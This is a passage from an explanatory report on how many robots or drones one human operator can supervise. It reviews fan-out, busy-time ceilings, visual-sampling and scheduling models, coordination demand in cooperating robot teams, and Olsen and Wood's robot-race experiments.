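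A ceiling derived from one definition of busy time does not carry over to another, so adding monitoring to the total would not solve the problem. Studies define busy time differently. Nehme's service times include decisions, whereas a log of open windows may miss a decision the operator makes while looking at the map. An analyst who applies the 70 percent rule has to measure busy time the same way as the study that supports it, or find a new ceiling by experiment.

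Averaging over a long period can also hide an overload. An operator who is busy half the time for 50 minutes and then works without pause for 10 has an average of 58 percent for the hour, well below the ceiling. If the emergency happens in those 10 minutes, the hourly average doesn't show how busy the operator is during it. Calculating busy time over every five minutes of a mission would reveal the overload.

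For the imaginary drone, the 70 percent rule is most useful for deciding which fleet sizes to test with real operators. Four and five drones are the obvious candidates, and the trials should record waiting, mistakes and missed events as well as busy time. If operators with five drones still notice problems promptly and make no more errors than operators with four, a calculated busy time of 72 percent is not a good reason to rule out the fifth drone.

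## Predicting which vehicle the operator attends to

A busy-time figure shows how busy an operator is but not which vehicle gets help first. Suppose three drones are heading for a defended area, and all three have sent alerts by the time the operator is free. Each will enter the area unless the operator reroutes it before its deadline. The operator can handle the drones in the order their alerts arrived or start with the one that has the least time left.

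| Drone, in order of call | Work needed (s) | Deadline (s) | Finish time in order of call (s) | Finish time by urgency (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 90 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 20 | 45 | 50 (late) | 40 |
| C | 20 | 25 | 70 (late) | 20 |

The operator works for 70 seconds in either order. An operator who takes the calls as they arrive lets two drones fly into the defended area, while one who takes the most urgent first lets none in. The average wait drops only from 27 seconds to 20. Two operators who are busy for the same amount of time can therefore lose different numbers of drones, and the one who chooses the better order can safely supervise more. Nehme's simulation can compare such attention strategies, but the analyst still has to find out which one real operators follow.

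### How often to look at a dial

The oldest models deal with looking rather than acting. In 1964 John Senders published a theory of how often a person should look at each instrument on a panel. It relies on the sampling theorem from communications engineering, which states that an observer needs at least 2W samples a second to reconstruct a signal whose highest frequency, or bandwidth, is W cycles a second.

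If one dial has a bandwidth of 0.1 cycles per second and another has 0.4, an ideal observer looks at the slow dial every 5 seconds and the fast one every 1.25 seconds, or one look per second in total. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) gives the average look as about 0.4 seconds, including eye movement, so the two dials would take up 40 percent of the observer's time. At 0.4 seconds per look, one person could follow at most twelve dials like the slow one, a limit that resembles fan-out.

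Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, describe how Senders tested the rule. Five students watched four dials with bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 cycles per second and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. They did this for an hour a day over 30 days while a camera filmed samples of their eye movements. The number of looks per second at each dial closely followed this line:

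Looks per second = 0.05 + 2.44W

The slope is fairly close to the predicted 2. But when Senders and colleagues tested high-school students with six dials, the slope was only 1.34, even after correcting for repeat looks, which a camera records as one long look when they fall on the same dial in succession. Students looked at the slowest dial about once every 4.5 seconds, although the rule required only one look every 17 seconds. They looked at the fastest dial somewhat less often than required.

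One explanation is that people forget what they saw. An observer who checks a slow dial only every 17 seconds may forget its last reading, and so become more uncertain about it even if the pointer has barely moved. Similarly, an operator may need to check a slow-changing drone more often than its behaviour alone would require, which leaves less time for faster-changing vehicles.

### Looking sooner when a reading is near its limit

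A fixed rate ignores what the observer saw last time. An operator who has just seen a drone near the edge of its permitted route should look again sooner than one who has seen it in the middle. Senders and colleagues worked out how long an observer can wait if the signal varies randomly around an average of zero. The observer should look again when:

ρY + nσ√(1 − ρ²) = L

Y is the last reading, L is the limit and σ is the signal's standard deviation. The correlation between the last reading and the present value is ρ, which starts at 1 and falls over time. The first term is the best guess of the present value, and the second is a safety margin that grows as the last reading ages. The observer chooses n according to the acceptable risk of missing a crossing.

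Suppose a drone's sideways drift has a standard deviation of 10 metres, its limit is 25 metres, and ρ falls as e^(−t/60), with t in seconds. With n set at 3, a risk of about 0.1 percent, an operator who last saw the drone exactly on course can wait 36 seconds before looking again. If the drone was already 15 metres off course towards the limit, the operator should look again after about 4 seconds.

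In the 1960s, researchers could not record eye movements and pointer positions together, so they could not check whether a dial's state affected when people looked at it. Eisma and colleagues recorded both while 86 students each watched seven 90-second videos of six dials. The chance that a student looked at a dial depended on its pointer's angle and speed, so the students were not visiting each dial at a fixed rate.

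### Adding the cost of not looking

These rules treat every dial as equally important, but missing a fuel warning is worse than missing a small change in heading. Carbonell (1966), in *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling*, modelled a jet pilot who can look at only one instrument at a time, so each look delays looks at the others. The model measures an instrument's urgency by the risk of leaving it unobserved. According to Eisma and colleagues, this risk depends on how serious it would be to exceed a limit and on the probability of exceeding it, which grows with the time since the last look. The best strategy is to look at the instrument with the highest risk, and each look resets that instrument's risk to zero.

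Suppose an operator last looked at two drones ten seconds ago. The first has a 4 percent chance of having strayed from its search area, which would lose 10 points. The second has a 1 percent chance of having entered a defended area, which would lose 100 points. The expected loss is 0.4 points for the first drone and 1 point for the second, so the operator should look at the second drone first, even though the first is four times as likely to have a problem.

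Carbonell, Ward and Senders (1968), in *A Queueing Model of Visual Sampling Experimental Validation*, compared the model with pilots' eye movements recorded in a Link trainer, a type of flight simulator. The simulated looks correlated well with the real ones. The evidence comes from only three pilots, whose flights Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969) describe in *Human Visual Sampling Processes*. It also doesn't show whether another way of looking would have served these pilots better.

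It is often hard to tell whether people look at something because it matters or because it changes quickly. In an early study of 40 pilots landing aircraft, Fitts and colleagues took frequent looks as a sign that an instrument was important. Moray later suggested that the pilots may have looked most often at the instruments with the fastest pointers. Eisma and colleagues point out that nobody could check this because the experimenters had not recorded the instrument readings.

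### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

Wickens and colleagues combined four influences on attention in the SEEV model. Observers are more likely to look at something the more it stands out from its background (salience), the more often they expect it to change (expectancy) and the more it matters (value). They are less likely to look at it the farther they must move their eyes or head to see it (effort).

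An ideal operator would divide attention mainly according to expectancy and value. Salience and effort help explain why real operators depart from this ideal. For example, a harmless flashing message may draw attention away from a drone in danger on a second screen. Designers can reduce such errors by making the most important problems the most noticeable and placing the displays that change most near the centre.

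Eisma and colleagues tested the effect of effort by rearranging the dials. Students' gaze matched the sampling rule more closely when the fast dials were in the middle than when they were in the corners. The experiment did not test value, because every dial mattered equally.

Senders and colleagues accidentally tested expectancy when the fastest of their six dials failed. The student monitoring the dials looked at the motionless one 20 times in the first minute, 6 times in the fifth and not at all in the tenth. Looking less often is sensible if a dial provides no useful information. But if a drone's data link freezes and its icon continues to show normal flight, the operator may gradually stop checking the drone when it most needs attention.

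### Choosing among tasks with deadlines

An operator has to act on what the displays show, and each action takes time, so the operator faces a scheduling problem. Tasks arrive with different values, durations and deadlines, and the operator has to decide which to do next.

Serving the task with the earliest deadline first works well when there is time for everything, but it can fail under overload. Suppose drone B in the opening example needs 40 seconds of work instead of 20. The operator can now save A and either B or C, but not all three. If B is worth 30 points and the others 10 each, starting with C, which has the earliest deadline, saves drones worth 20 points in total, while starting with B saves drones worth 40.

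The number of possible orders also grows quickly, from 6 for three waiting tasks to 720 for six. New tasks may arrive while the operator is deciding. A good policy may put off a long task because a more urgent one is likely to appear before the operator could finish it.

In a 1978 paper, Sheridan and Tulga modelled how people allocate attention among several tasks and found that operators could not work out the optimal scheduling rules. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, cite this finding and add that people are often poor schedulers, particularly under time pressure. They saw similar difficulties in their experiment with teams of robots.

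### Attention errors with eight robots

In that experiment, 16 people supervised simulated robots that searched a building for 22 objects. The operator chose where each robot should go, changed its route when necessary, and helped it pick up an object by finding a named city on a map, which stood in for examining a camera image. The score after eight minutes was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still in the building.

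Each person worked with two, four, six and eight robots. The average number of objects collected peaked at about six robots, and the number of robots lost rose steadily with team size. Scores were best with four to six robots.

Operators with eight robots could have scored as well as those with six by leaving two idle, but only three people did so. The others tended to send too many robots into the building. In the last minute, they had to bring out robots that had not yet collected anything, and they could not reach them all in time. Part of the apparent limit of six therefore came from how people scheduled their work, which the average scores alone do not show.

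### Computing a better order

Crandall and colleagues then used a discrete-event simulation to look for a better way to divide attention among eight robots. They estimated from the recorded sessions how robots behaved with and without attention and how long people took to choose the next robot. They kept these estimates fixed and changed only the rule for choosing a robot.

The rule ranked robots by state, such as needing a destination, needing a new route or being ready to pick up an object. A robot making good progress always came last, which left 24 possible rankings of the other four states. The ranking could change every minute, so an eight-minute mission had 24⁸, or about 110 billion, possible strategies. The researchers could not try them all, so they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and alters and recombines others.

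The best strategy it found gave low priority to sending robots into the building in the last three minutes. Compared with people, the strategy put less emphasis on changing routes in the second to fifth minutes and more from the sixth minute onwards, when robots had to start leaving. The simulation predicted that operators who followed this strategy would collect more than one extra object per session, lose fewer than half as many robots and score almost three points more.

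### Whether guidance helped

The researchers tested the strategy with 12 people, who each supervised eight robots in three control modes. In manual mode, the operator chose the next robot. In guided mode, the software highlighted the robots it recommended, but the operator could ignore the advice. In automatic mode, the operator pressed a button marked "Next" and the software chose the robot, although the operator could switch off the selection of a particular robot.

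| | Manual | Guided | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the computed strategy | about 50% | about 60% | over 95% |
| Extra time per interaction, compared with manual | none | about 0.6 s | about 1.6 s |

The average score was lowest in automatic mode, but differences between modes were not statistically significant. With only 12 people, a modest benefit or harm could easily have been missed. The experiment gives no evidence that computed guidance raises the number of robots one person can supervise.

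The longer interactions help explain why the automatic mode did not produce the predicted gain. When the software chose a robot, people sometimes needed more time to understand its situation. The original predictions relied on interaction times staying the same when the order in which operators attended to the robots changed. When Crandall and colleagues entered the measured times into the model, the predictions for automatic mode fitted the results.

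They also corrected for a computer upgrade that had made the mouse wheel more sensitive. The upgrade cut the average map search from 20 seconds to 15 and raised scores, regardless of how people divided their attention. The computed strategy was still the best the model found after this change, but the simulation showed that operators much faster or slower than average at the map search should follow different strategies. A single recommended order may therefore suit these operators less well than average ones.

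Eight of the 12 participants preferred guided mode, and eight liked automatic mode least. Many were frustrated when they could not select the robot they wanted, although participants reported a lower workload in automatic mode than in the other two. Crandall and colleagues concluded that such models should guide operators but leave the final choice to them. Guidance did not significantly improve scores, so the evidence for it comes from participants' preferences and comments.

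### When the operator does not know every vehicle's state

A schedule can be optimal only if the operator or the software knows each vehicle's state, including whether it is in trouble. In Cummings and Mitchell's four-aircraft experiment, most waiting came from problems that operators had not noticed.

Alerts can make a problem conspicuous before the operator happens to look at the right part of the display. Senders and colleagues tested a simple version by replacing one moving pointer with an indicator that showed only whether the signal was above or below its limit. On average, students looked at it less often than their looks at the other dials would predict, but some looked at it more. The researchers thought that a signal noticeable from the corner of the eye would probably further reduce the need for checking. With this kind of indicator, however, the operator can't see how far a reading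 has gone past its limit, which may matter when two vehicles raise alerts together.

Prompts can also help an operator who has overlooked a vehicle. In Crandall and colleagues' experiment, several people said the recommendations had drawn their attention to robots they might otherwise have missed. But the test was favourable, because the software had accurate data on the robots' states and the objects' locations. A real drone with a faulty navigation system may report that it is on course, and the software would then recommend helping another vehicle. Operators also need an independent way to check the prompts, or they may follow bad advice or stop trusting good advice.

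Planners can avoid some of these choices by arranging for vehicles to need help at different times. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, imagined three driverless cars that could handle ordinary roads but needed remote control at roundabouts. If the cars keep the right distances, only one is at a roundabout at any moment. When the cars take different routes, finding the best spacing is NP-complete, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. For up to about five cars, a computer can try every arrangement.

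Such a plan also depends on the cars keeping to their schedule. If they can pull over, an early car can wait until the operator is free. If they must move with the surrounding traffic, two may reach roundabouts at the same time despite the planned gap. Nickerson and Skiena conclude that the operator should then send the cars through the city one at a time, which removes the advantage of having one operator supervise several cars.

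## Adjusting the number when vehicles must cooperate

When vehicles make separate journeys, a planner can schedule them so that they need the operator at different times. Vehicles that share a task often need help at the same time, and one can stop making progress because of another. Suppose two drones locate a radio transmitter by taking bearings on it from different positions. If one drifts out of position, the other's bearings are of little use, even if it is flying perfectly.

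The fan-out formula treats neglect time as a property of each drone, but in this mission, how long the operator can leave the second drone unattended depends on what the first is doing. The formula also omits the work of matching the drones' movements and the time one drone waits for the other. Measuring each drone alone would miss both.

### How command effort grows with the fleet

In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis classify an operator's tasks by how quickly the effort grows as vehicles are added. They borrow the notation computer scientists use to describe how a program's running time grows with the size of the problem.

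If the operator draws a search area on a map and the drones divide it among themselves, the operator's effort is constant, written O(1), because the same drawing serves four drones or forty. If the operator sets a separate route for each of n drones, the effort grows in proportion to the fleet, written O(n). *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) puts authenticating weapons releases in this class, since the operator must deal with each release in turn. If the operator must time several routes so that the drones attack together, the effort grows faster than the fleet, written O(>n).

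For example, an operator might use two robots to push a box. When one robot pushes its corner, the box turns, so the operator has to move the other robot to straighten it, and then the first needs attention again.

A fleet of n vehicles contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The table shows how much operator time the imaginary drones would need per round if each command took 20 seconds and matching the timing of each pair took an additional 2 seconds.

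| Drones | Possible pairs | One command for the group (s) | Independent drones (s) | Every pair coordinated (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 20 | 80 | 92 |
| 8 | 28 | 20 | 160 | 216 |
| 12 | 66 | 20 | 240 | 372 |

An independent drone needs the operator once every 120 seconds, which gives the ideal limit of six drones. With 2 extra seconds for each pair of drones, five drones take up the operator's full 120 seconds. With 5 extra seconds per pair, the limit is four.

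Counting every pair overstates the coordination effort for many missions. Eight drones that work in fixed pairs have only four pairs to coordinate, so the effort grows in proportion to the fleet. The shape of the curve is also uncertain, and Sycara and Lewis present it as a hypothesis. They concentrated their research on the other two kinds of control because earlier experiments had suggested that coordinating robots by hand is extremely difficult even in small teams.

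Adding operators helps less when vehicles depend on one another. Wang, Lewis and Chien point out in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* that an operator whose robot needs help from a colleague's robot must find that colleague and agree on what to do. According to *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), current deployments still assign an operator or a team to each robot and rely on operators talking to each other.

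### Measuring coordination demand

Wang and Lewis (2007), in *Assessing coordination overhead in control of robot teams*, extended the neglect-time model to robots that must cooperate. They divide the time between interactions with a robot into two parts. Occupied time (OT) is the time the operator spends controlling other robots to keep them in step with that robot, and free time (FT) is what remains. Coordination demand (CD) is the occupied share:

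CD = OT / NT = 1 − FT / NT

All three times are totals in seconds, and NT is the sum of OT and FT. Coordination demand is 0 if the robot's partners need nothing from the operator during that time and 1 if they need all of it. A related measure, team attention demand (TAD), gives the share of the operator's whole time that the joint task takes up:

TAD = (IT + OT) / (IT + NT)

Suppose each of the two direction-finding drones needs 20 seconds of commands before a joint run of 100 seconds, and neither can start until both are ready. The operator commands drone A, which then hovers for 20 seconds while the operator commands drone B. Both drones take bearings for 100 seconds, then repeat the cycle. Between interactions with A, the operator spends 20 seconds on B and has 100 seconds free, so A's coordination demand is 20/120, or 17 percent.

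B's route may also force a change to A's. If the operator then has to spend another 20 seconds on A before the run can begin, the round lasts 160 seconds. The table compares both cases with two independent drones that also stop while receiving commands and never need help at the same time.

| | Independent drones | Cooperating pair | Pair with a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of round (s) | 120 | 140 | 160 |
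| Operator's busy time | 33% | 29% | 38% |
| Time each drone spends working | 83% | 71% | 63% |
| Coordination demand | 0 | 17% | 17% for A, 29% for B |
| Drones one person could supervise | 6 | 6 (three pairs) | 4 (two pairs) |

The cooperating pair takes less of the operator's time than two independent drones, but only because the drones spend more of each round waiting.

The limits in the last row come from treating a pair as one vehicle. A pair that needs 40 seconds of commands has a fan-out of 100/40 + 1 = 3.5, and one that needs 60 seconds has a fan-out of 2.7. The finite-source queue can also treat a pair as one vehicle. Two pairs that need a correction each round would keep the operator busy 66 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for four independent drones. Both figures are under a 70 percent ceiling, but the average wait would rise from 13 seconds to more than 22, and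 the average number of drones working would fall from 3.0 to 2.2.

### Experiments with cooperating robots

In Wang and Lewis's experiment, 14 people with no experience of controlling robots used two simulated robots to push a box along a hallway. Each person did three eight-minute sessions. In one, they steered two identical robots by hand. In the other two, they could also give the robots waypoints, once with two identical robots and once with two different ones. They played a matching game in their spare time, which let the researchers estimate how much spare time they had.

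Nobody managed to play the game while steering the robots by hand, so coordination demand was 1. The task made that result almost inevitable, because the box stopped as soon as the operator neglected both robots. When operators used waypoints, the robots could push at the same time and the operators had some free time. Coordination demand with identical robots was 0.23 and 0.17 for two participants whose behaviour the researchers examined individually.

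The two different robots took up significantly more of the operator's attention than the identical ones, and they bumped the box more often. In the mismatched pair, one robot was faster, so some operators gave it shorter paths to keep it from getting ahead, while others gave both robots the same path and then had to help the slower one catch up. The amount of coordination therefore depends on both the number of vehicles and how well they match.

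*Human Control of Cooperating Robots* (Wang, 2008) tested the measure under both tight and weak cooperation. *Assessing cooperation in human control of heterogeneous robots* (Wang, Wang and Lewis, 2008) adapted it to teams that combined different types of robot. In the test of weak cooperation, 19 participants searched simulated buildings for victims using three "explorers", which could map but had no cameras, and three "inspectors", which had cameras but could not map. They could mark a victim's position only in an area an explorer had already mapped.

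Each person completed three 15-minute searches. The explorers' scanners had a range of 20 metres in one search and 5 metres in the other two. In one of the 5-metre searches, each explorer automatically followed an inspector. Compared with manual coordination at the same range, automatic following significantly reduced the inspectors' coordination demand and the total time people spent controlling robots. People also found more victims, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

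The researchers found no correlation between coordination demand and the number of victims found, so it should not replace a measure of mission performance. The longer scanner range increased the explorers' coordination demand, yet people explored more of the building and found more victims. A larger map gave them more places to send the inspectors. In one session with the long-range scanners, coordination demand was only 0.185 for explorers and 0.06 for inspectors, which the researchers attributed to the participant ignoring some robots while attending to others.

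### When software coordinates the vehicles

Wang and Lewis (2007) reasoned in *Human control for cooperating robot teams* that if robots coordinate themselves, the demand on the operator should fall by the amount that coordination previously required. In the direction-finding example, a single 20-second command to both drones could replace 60 seconds of separate commands. The formula would then allow six pairs, or twelve drones, instead of two pairs. This assumes that the software keeps the drones in step for the full 100 seconds and that the operator needs no extra time to check what it has done.

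Wang, Lewis and Chien's experiment shows why the second assumption may fail. Each of 30 two-person teams spent 25 minutes supervising 24 simulated robots that searched for victims. The operators set the robots' routes in half the teams, while in the other half the robots planned their own and shared their plans with nearby robots to avoid collisions and search different areas.

| Average per team | Operators set routes | Robots planned routes |
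|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Area explored (m²) | 639 | 730 |
| Missed victim sightings | 43 | 70 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim (s) | 19 | 31 |

Automatic planning helped mainly by keeping the robots moving. When operators set the routes, they left an average of about four robots without a route. The number of victims found per square metre did not differ significantly between the two groups.

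Robots that cover more ground pass more victims, so some of the extra missed sightings were to be expected. The longer marking time matters more for fan-out, because it suggests operators needed longer to work out where a robot was and what its camera showed. If the imaginary drone's interaction time rose in the same proportion, from 20 to 34 seconds, its neglect time would have to rise from 100 to about 170 seconds to keep the limit at six. Teams with automatic planning did, however, mark victims' positions more accurately.

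Lewis, Lee and Chien (2011), in *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, also concluded that automatic path planning improved performance but might weaken situation awareness. Their paper probably reports the larger study that produced these results, so it is not independent confirmation.

Recent systems still give the operator a good deal to monitor. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a system for coordinating teams of different robots, the main operator uses six screens to track the mission's progress, manage the places the robots should visit, and find and clear faults. The operator can also steer any robot by hand. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a person corrected the software when it mistook disinfectant for a fire extinguisher. To catch such a mistake, someone must attend to one object that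 one robot has seen, which commanding the group as a whole does not involve.

Vehicles can also compete for the operator's attention. *Neglect Tolerant Teaming* (Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson, 2003) illustrates this with two robots that must cross a room by one of three routes, the shortest of which requires the operator's full attention. In the paper's simplified version, both robots reach their goals in 11 moves if neither tries the shortest route. If only one tries it, that robot needs 7 moves and the other 19. If both try it, they interfere with each other and need 16 each. Each robot finishes sooner by trying the shortest route whatever the other does, but if both try it, both take longer than if neither had. Software that coordinates a team therefore has to divide the operator's time as well as the work.

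### Letting a swarm settle before the next command

Robots in a swarm coordinate by following simple rules about their neighbours, and they need time to settle after each command. A swarm may therefore do better if the operator waits a while before giving the next one, an effect called neglect benevolence. The usual assumption is the opposite, that a vehicle's performance declines as soon as the operator stops attending to it.

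In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) studied 21 people who each guided 40 simulated robots in a search for targets. When the operator ordered a new heading, each robot's version of it was off by a random amount. The robots then corrected these errors by averaging their headings with their neighbours' every two seconds. Another order given before the headings converged introduced new errors and could split the swarm. Splitting mattered because a target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once.

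Participants searched once without delay and once with a 10-second delay in each direction between them and the swarm. The delay made them wait to see what each order had done, so they gave an average of 18 commands instead of 28. The swarm stayed better connected, but people found 16.7 targets, compared with 19.9 without the delay. In a third search, a display that predicted the robots' positions raised the number of targets found to 18.9 despite the delay. The experiment supports the idea that waiting helps a swarm hold together, but it does not show that waiting improves the search, because the delay also made the swarm harder to steer.

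Other evidence suggests that the timing of commands can affect results directly. Kolling and colleagues describe a target search in which people who gave frequent commands performed worse than those who let the swarm adjust, and they cite a mathematical proof that neglect benevolence exists for one class of systems. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) asked people to choose when to tell a swarm to change shape. The earliest command does not always produce the new shape soonest. People learned to approximate the best timing, and displays showing how close the robots were to agreement could help.

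For such a swarm, an analyst needs to measure a settling time as well as a neglect time. If a swarm takes 40 seconds to settle and can run unattended for 100 seconds, the operator should normally return between 40 and 100 seconds after the last command. The operator can spend the first 40 seconds on other groups, but this does not increase fan-out because the 100-second neglect time already includes those 40 seconds. If a threat appears after 10 seconds, the operator has to choose between disrupting the swarm and responding late.

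### Does automated coordination remove the human limit?

If one command can direct a group of any size, the operator's effort stays constant as vehicles are added, but only while the operator can treat the fleet as a single group. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes a field experiment in which one user commanded 174 vehicles. Kolling and colleagues note that if the operator splits a swarm into independent groups, the effort grows with the number of groups, and it may grow faster if the groups interfere with one another.

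Designers also have to decide in advance how a swarm will behave, which makes the swarm hard to redirect when something unexpected happens. Sycara and Lewis report an experiment in which 32 people helped a simulated swarm gather information that appeared at random places. An algorithm designed for the task did better without them in open surroundings, but people who could select groups of robots and change their behaviour outperformed the algorithm where there were walls and hallways. In a pilot experiment for Wang's thesis, a combination of human and automatic control outperformed either one alone. Removing the operator to allow a larger fleet could therefore make the mission less successful in difficult surroundings.

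The operator must still attend to individual vehicles when they have faults. Suppose group commands take up 10 percent of the operator's time whatever the size of the fleet, and each drone has one fault an hour that takes a minute to fix. With 36 drones, faults take up another 60 percent, which brings the operator's workload to a 70 percent ceiling. Halving the fault rate would raise the limit to 72 drones, whereas making group commands instantaneous would raise it only to 42.

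Better alerts can speed up recovery somewhat, though they do not shorten the repair itself. Sycara and Lewis found that operators performed better when robots reported their own difficulties. Operators who saw only one request at a time did worse than those who saw the whole list, even though every fault in that experiment took equally long to repair.

A fault in the coordination software could also stop all 36 drones at once, and the last drone would then wait 35 minutes for repair.

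## Testing the estimate with human operators

Testing a predicted fleet size requires giving operators the vehicles and measuring how many they keep working. Researchers have done this mostly with simulated ground robots. Some found that the fan-out formulas overestimate how many vehicles an operator can handle, while others found that they underestimate it. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how researchers measured neglect time and what they counted as a working vehicle.

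### Two ways to measure fan-out

One way to test the estimate is to look for the performance plateau. This directly measures how much each extra vehicle improves performance, but it takes many trials. In Olsen and Wood's example, an experimenter who expects the plateau to lie between 4 and 12 robots has to test each size in that range, with enough people at each size to average out differences in skill. A realistic task lasts from 20 minutes to several hours. In a hypothetical study, testing fleets of two to eight drones on 30-minute missions, with 12 operators at each size, would take 42 hours, not counting training.

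The quicker method is to give each operator more vehicles than anyone could handle and take the average number active as the measured fan-out. This method tests only one fleet size, so the same 12 operators would need 6 hours.

The surplus vehicles can bias the count, because people have to look past them to find the ones they are using. Olsen and Wood accepted this bias because they wanted to compare interfaces and expected it to affect every interface equally. The bias matters more when the goal is to decide how many vehicles to assign to a person.

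The surplus also means that the operator always has an idle vehicle to restart. In the queueing model, an operator with a very large fleet keeps almost five drones working on average, but an operator with exactly five keeps only 3.6 working. A measured fan-out of five therefore does not mean that a person with five drones would keep them all busy.

Crandall and Cummings (2007) point out in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* that a count of active vehicles also doesn't show whether they are doing anything useful. A drone flying to the wrong place still counts as active. The plateau method avoids this problem because it measures the work done.

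### When the task runs out of work

Task saturation occurs when an operator could control more robots than the task can use. Whetten and colleagues identified it as a limit in their mine-clearing experiment.

In Olsen and Wood's first tests, users directed simulated robots through a maze to find targets. All the robots started in the top left corner, where there was too little unexplored territory within reach to occupy many of them. As the explored area grew, users kept attending to the robots in front instead of bringing up those behind. Olsen and Wood then spread the robots around the edge of the maze, which solved this problem but made the search less realistic.

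Users also ran out of work much sooner when the whole maze was visible from the start, because they only had to plan routes to the targets and didn't have to explore. The researchers had meant to compare two displays but found that they had created two different tasks. They used hidden mazes for the main tests.

Saturation can also set in during a run. In 18 runs by eight people using the most capable robots, the number of active robots rose as users got them moving and fell as the targets were found. The measured average therefore depends on when counting stops. Suppose an operator keeps eight robots active for six minutes, then three for the last four minutes because little work remains. The average is six, even though the operator managed eight while there was work for them.

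An experimenter can check for saturation by adding targets or enlarging the search area. If more robots then become active, the task was limiting the number of active robots.

### Olsen and Wood's robot races

Olsen and Wood at first paid students to take part one at a time. Some made little effort and just collected their money, and videotapes showed that they could easily have kept more robots active. The researchers then held races in which eight people in a room worked on identical mazes, and the first three in each race won cash prizes. Measured fan-out became much higher and more uniform.

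The tests used three types of robot with the same controls. The simple robot drove straight towards its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The bouncing robot bounced off obstacles and kept going as long as it could get closer to its goal. The planning robot detected obstacles within a certain radius and worked out a path around them.

In the first competition, each of the eight people had 18 robots and had to find ten targets in a maze with an obstacle density of 35 percent. Each person ran two races with simple robots, three with bouncing robots and three with planning robots, making 64 races in total. A second competition used the same design with an obstacle density of 22 percent.

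| Robot | Obstacle density | Mean fan-out | Mean activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

The same person with the same controls could keep several times as many planning robots active as simple ones. Clearing some of the obstacles raised fan-out by 78 percent for the planning robots, 26 percent for the simple robots and 14 percent for the bouncing robots. Fan-out measured on easy ground may therefore be a poor guide to fan-out on difficult ground, particularly for a capable robot.

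Olsen and Wood were mainly interested in interaction effort, which they calculated here by dividing activity time by measured fan-out. They reasoned that if their formula was correct, effort should depend only on the interface and so be the same for all three robots. The differences in effort between robots were not statistically significant in either competition, which they took as support for the formula.

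### How far the test is circular

Olsen and Wood calculated effort from the fan-out they had measured, so putting that effort back into their formula must return the same fan-out.

The calculated effort equals the average time between commands in any run where each command starts one period of activity, however long those periods are. Suppose a user gives 200 commands in 600 seconds, and each command keeps a robot active for 15 seconds. The robots are active for a combined 3,000 seconds, so the average number active is 3,000/600 = 5. Effort is then 15/5 = 3 seconds, which is also the average time between commands (600/200).

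The races therefore tested whether people gave commands at the same pace whichever robot they had. The pace was approximately the same, and the test was informative because the pace could have differed. But the interval between commands includes any time the user spent hesitating or resting, and the races did not show how much of that interval a robot needed.

The lack of a significant difference does not prove that effort was constant. With the sparser obstacles, effort was 26 percent higher for bouncing robots than for planning robots. In a later test, Olsen and Wood took increases of 25 and 26 percent as evidence that a worse display required more effort.

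A fairer test uses the effort measured in one competition to predict fan-out in the other. The table does this with the published averages, combining the effort measured among dense obstacles with the activity time among sparse ones.

| Robot | Predicted fan-out | Measured fan-out | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.63 | 1.84 | −11% |
| Bouncing | 4.10 | 3.36 | +22% |
| Planning | 8.40 | 9.09 | −8% |

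These errors are small enough for the formula to be useful, at least with similar mazes and an unchanged interface. Trials are still necessary, because the prediction depends on an activity time measured while people use the robots in the new maze. Measuring effort from free time instead, as Olsen and Goodrich proposed, would avoid this circularity.

### Where interaction effort changed

In a third competition, Olsen and Wood kept the dense obstacles but reduced the display from 1600 by 1200 pixels to 800 by 600. The maze no longer fitted on the screen, so users had to scroll. Fan-out fell to 1.12 for simple robots, 2.47 for bouncing robots and 3.97 for planning robots.

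With the worse interface, effort rose for all three types of robot, as the researchers expected. But it rose by 46 percent for the simple robots and only about 25 percent for the others, although all three had the same controls. The researchers noticed that an operator with a fan-out barely above one was almost fully occupied with a single robot. The work itself had changed, because that operator spent nearly all the time entering commands and little of it planning.

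A fourth competition varied the robots' speed, which affects how long they can run without help but doesn't change their intelligence or interface. Users kept an average of 4.44 bouncing robots active at the slowest speed and 1.62 at the fastest. With the fastest simple robots, the average was 0.89, so users could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

Effort for the bouncing robots fell from 3.51 at the slowest speed to 2.53 at the fastest. Olsen and Wood attributed the drop to monitoring and context switching, which take less effort when fewer robots are active.

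The change is large enough to distort a prediction. Combining the effort measured with the fastest bouncing robots and the activity time of the slowest gives a predicted fan-out of 5.4, about 20 percent higher than the 4.44 users achieved.

### Predicting the performance of a three-robot team

Crandall and colleagues avoided this circularity in their test by measuring neglect and interaction times with one group of people and using those times to predict how well another group would perform.

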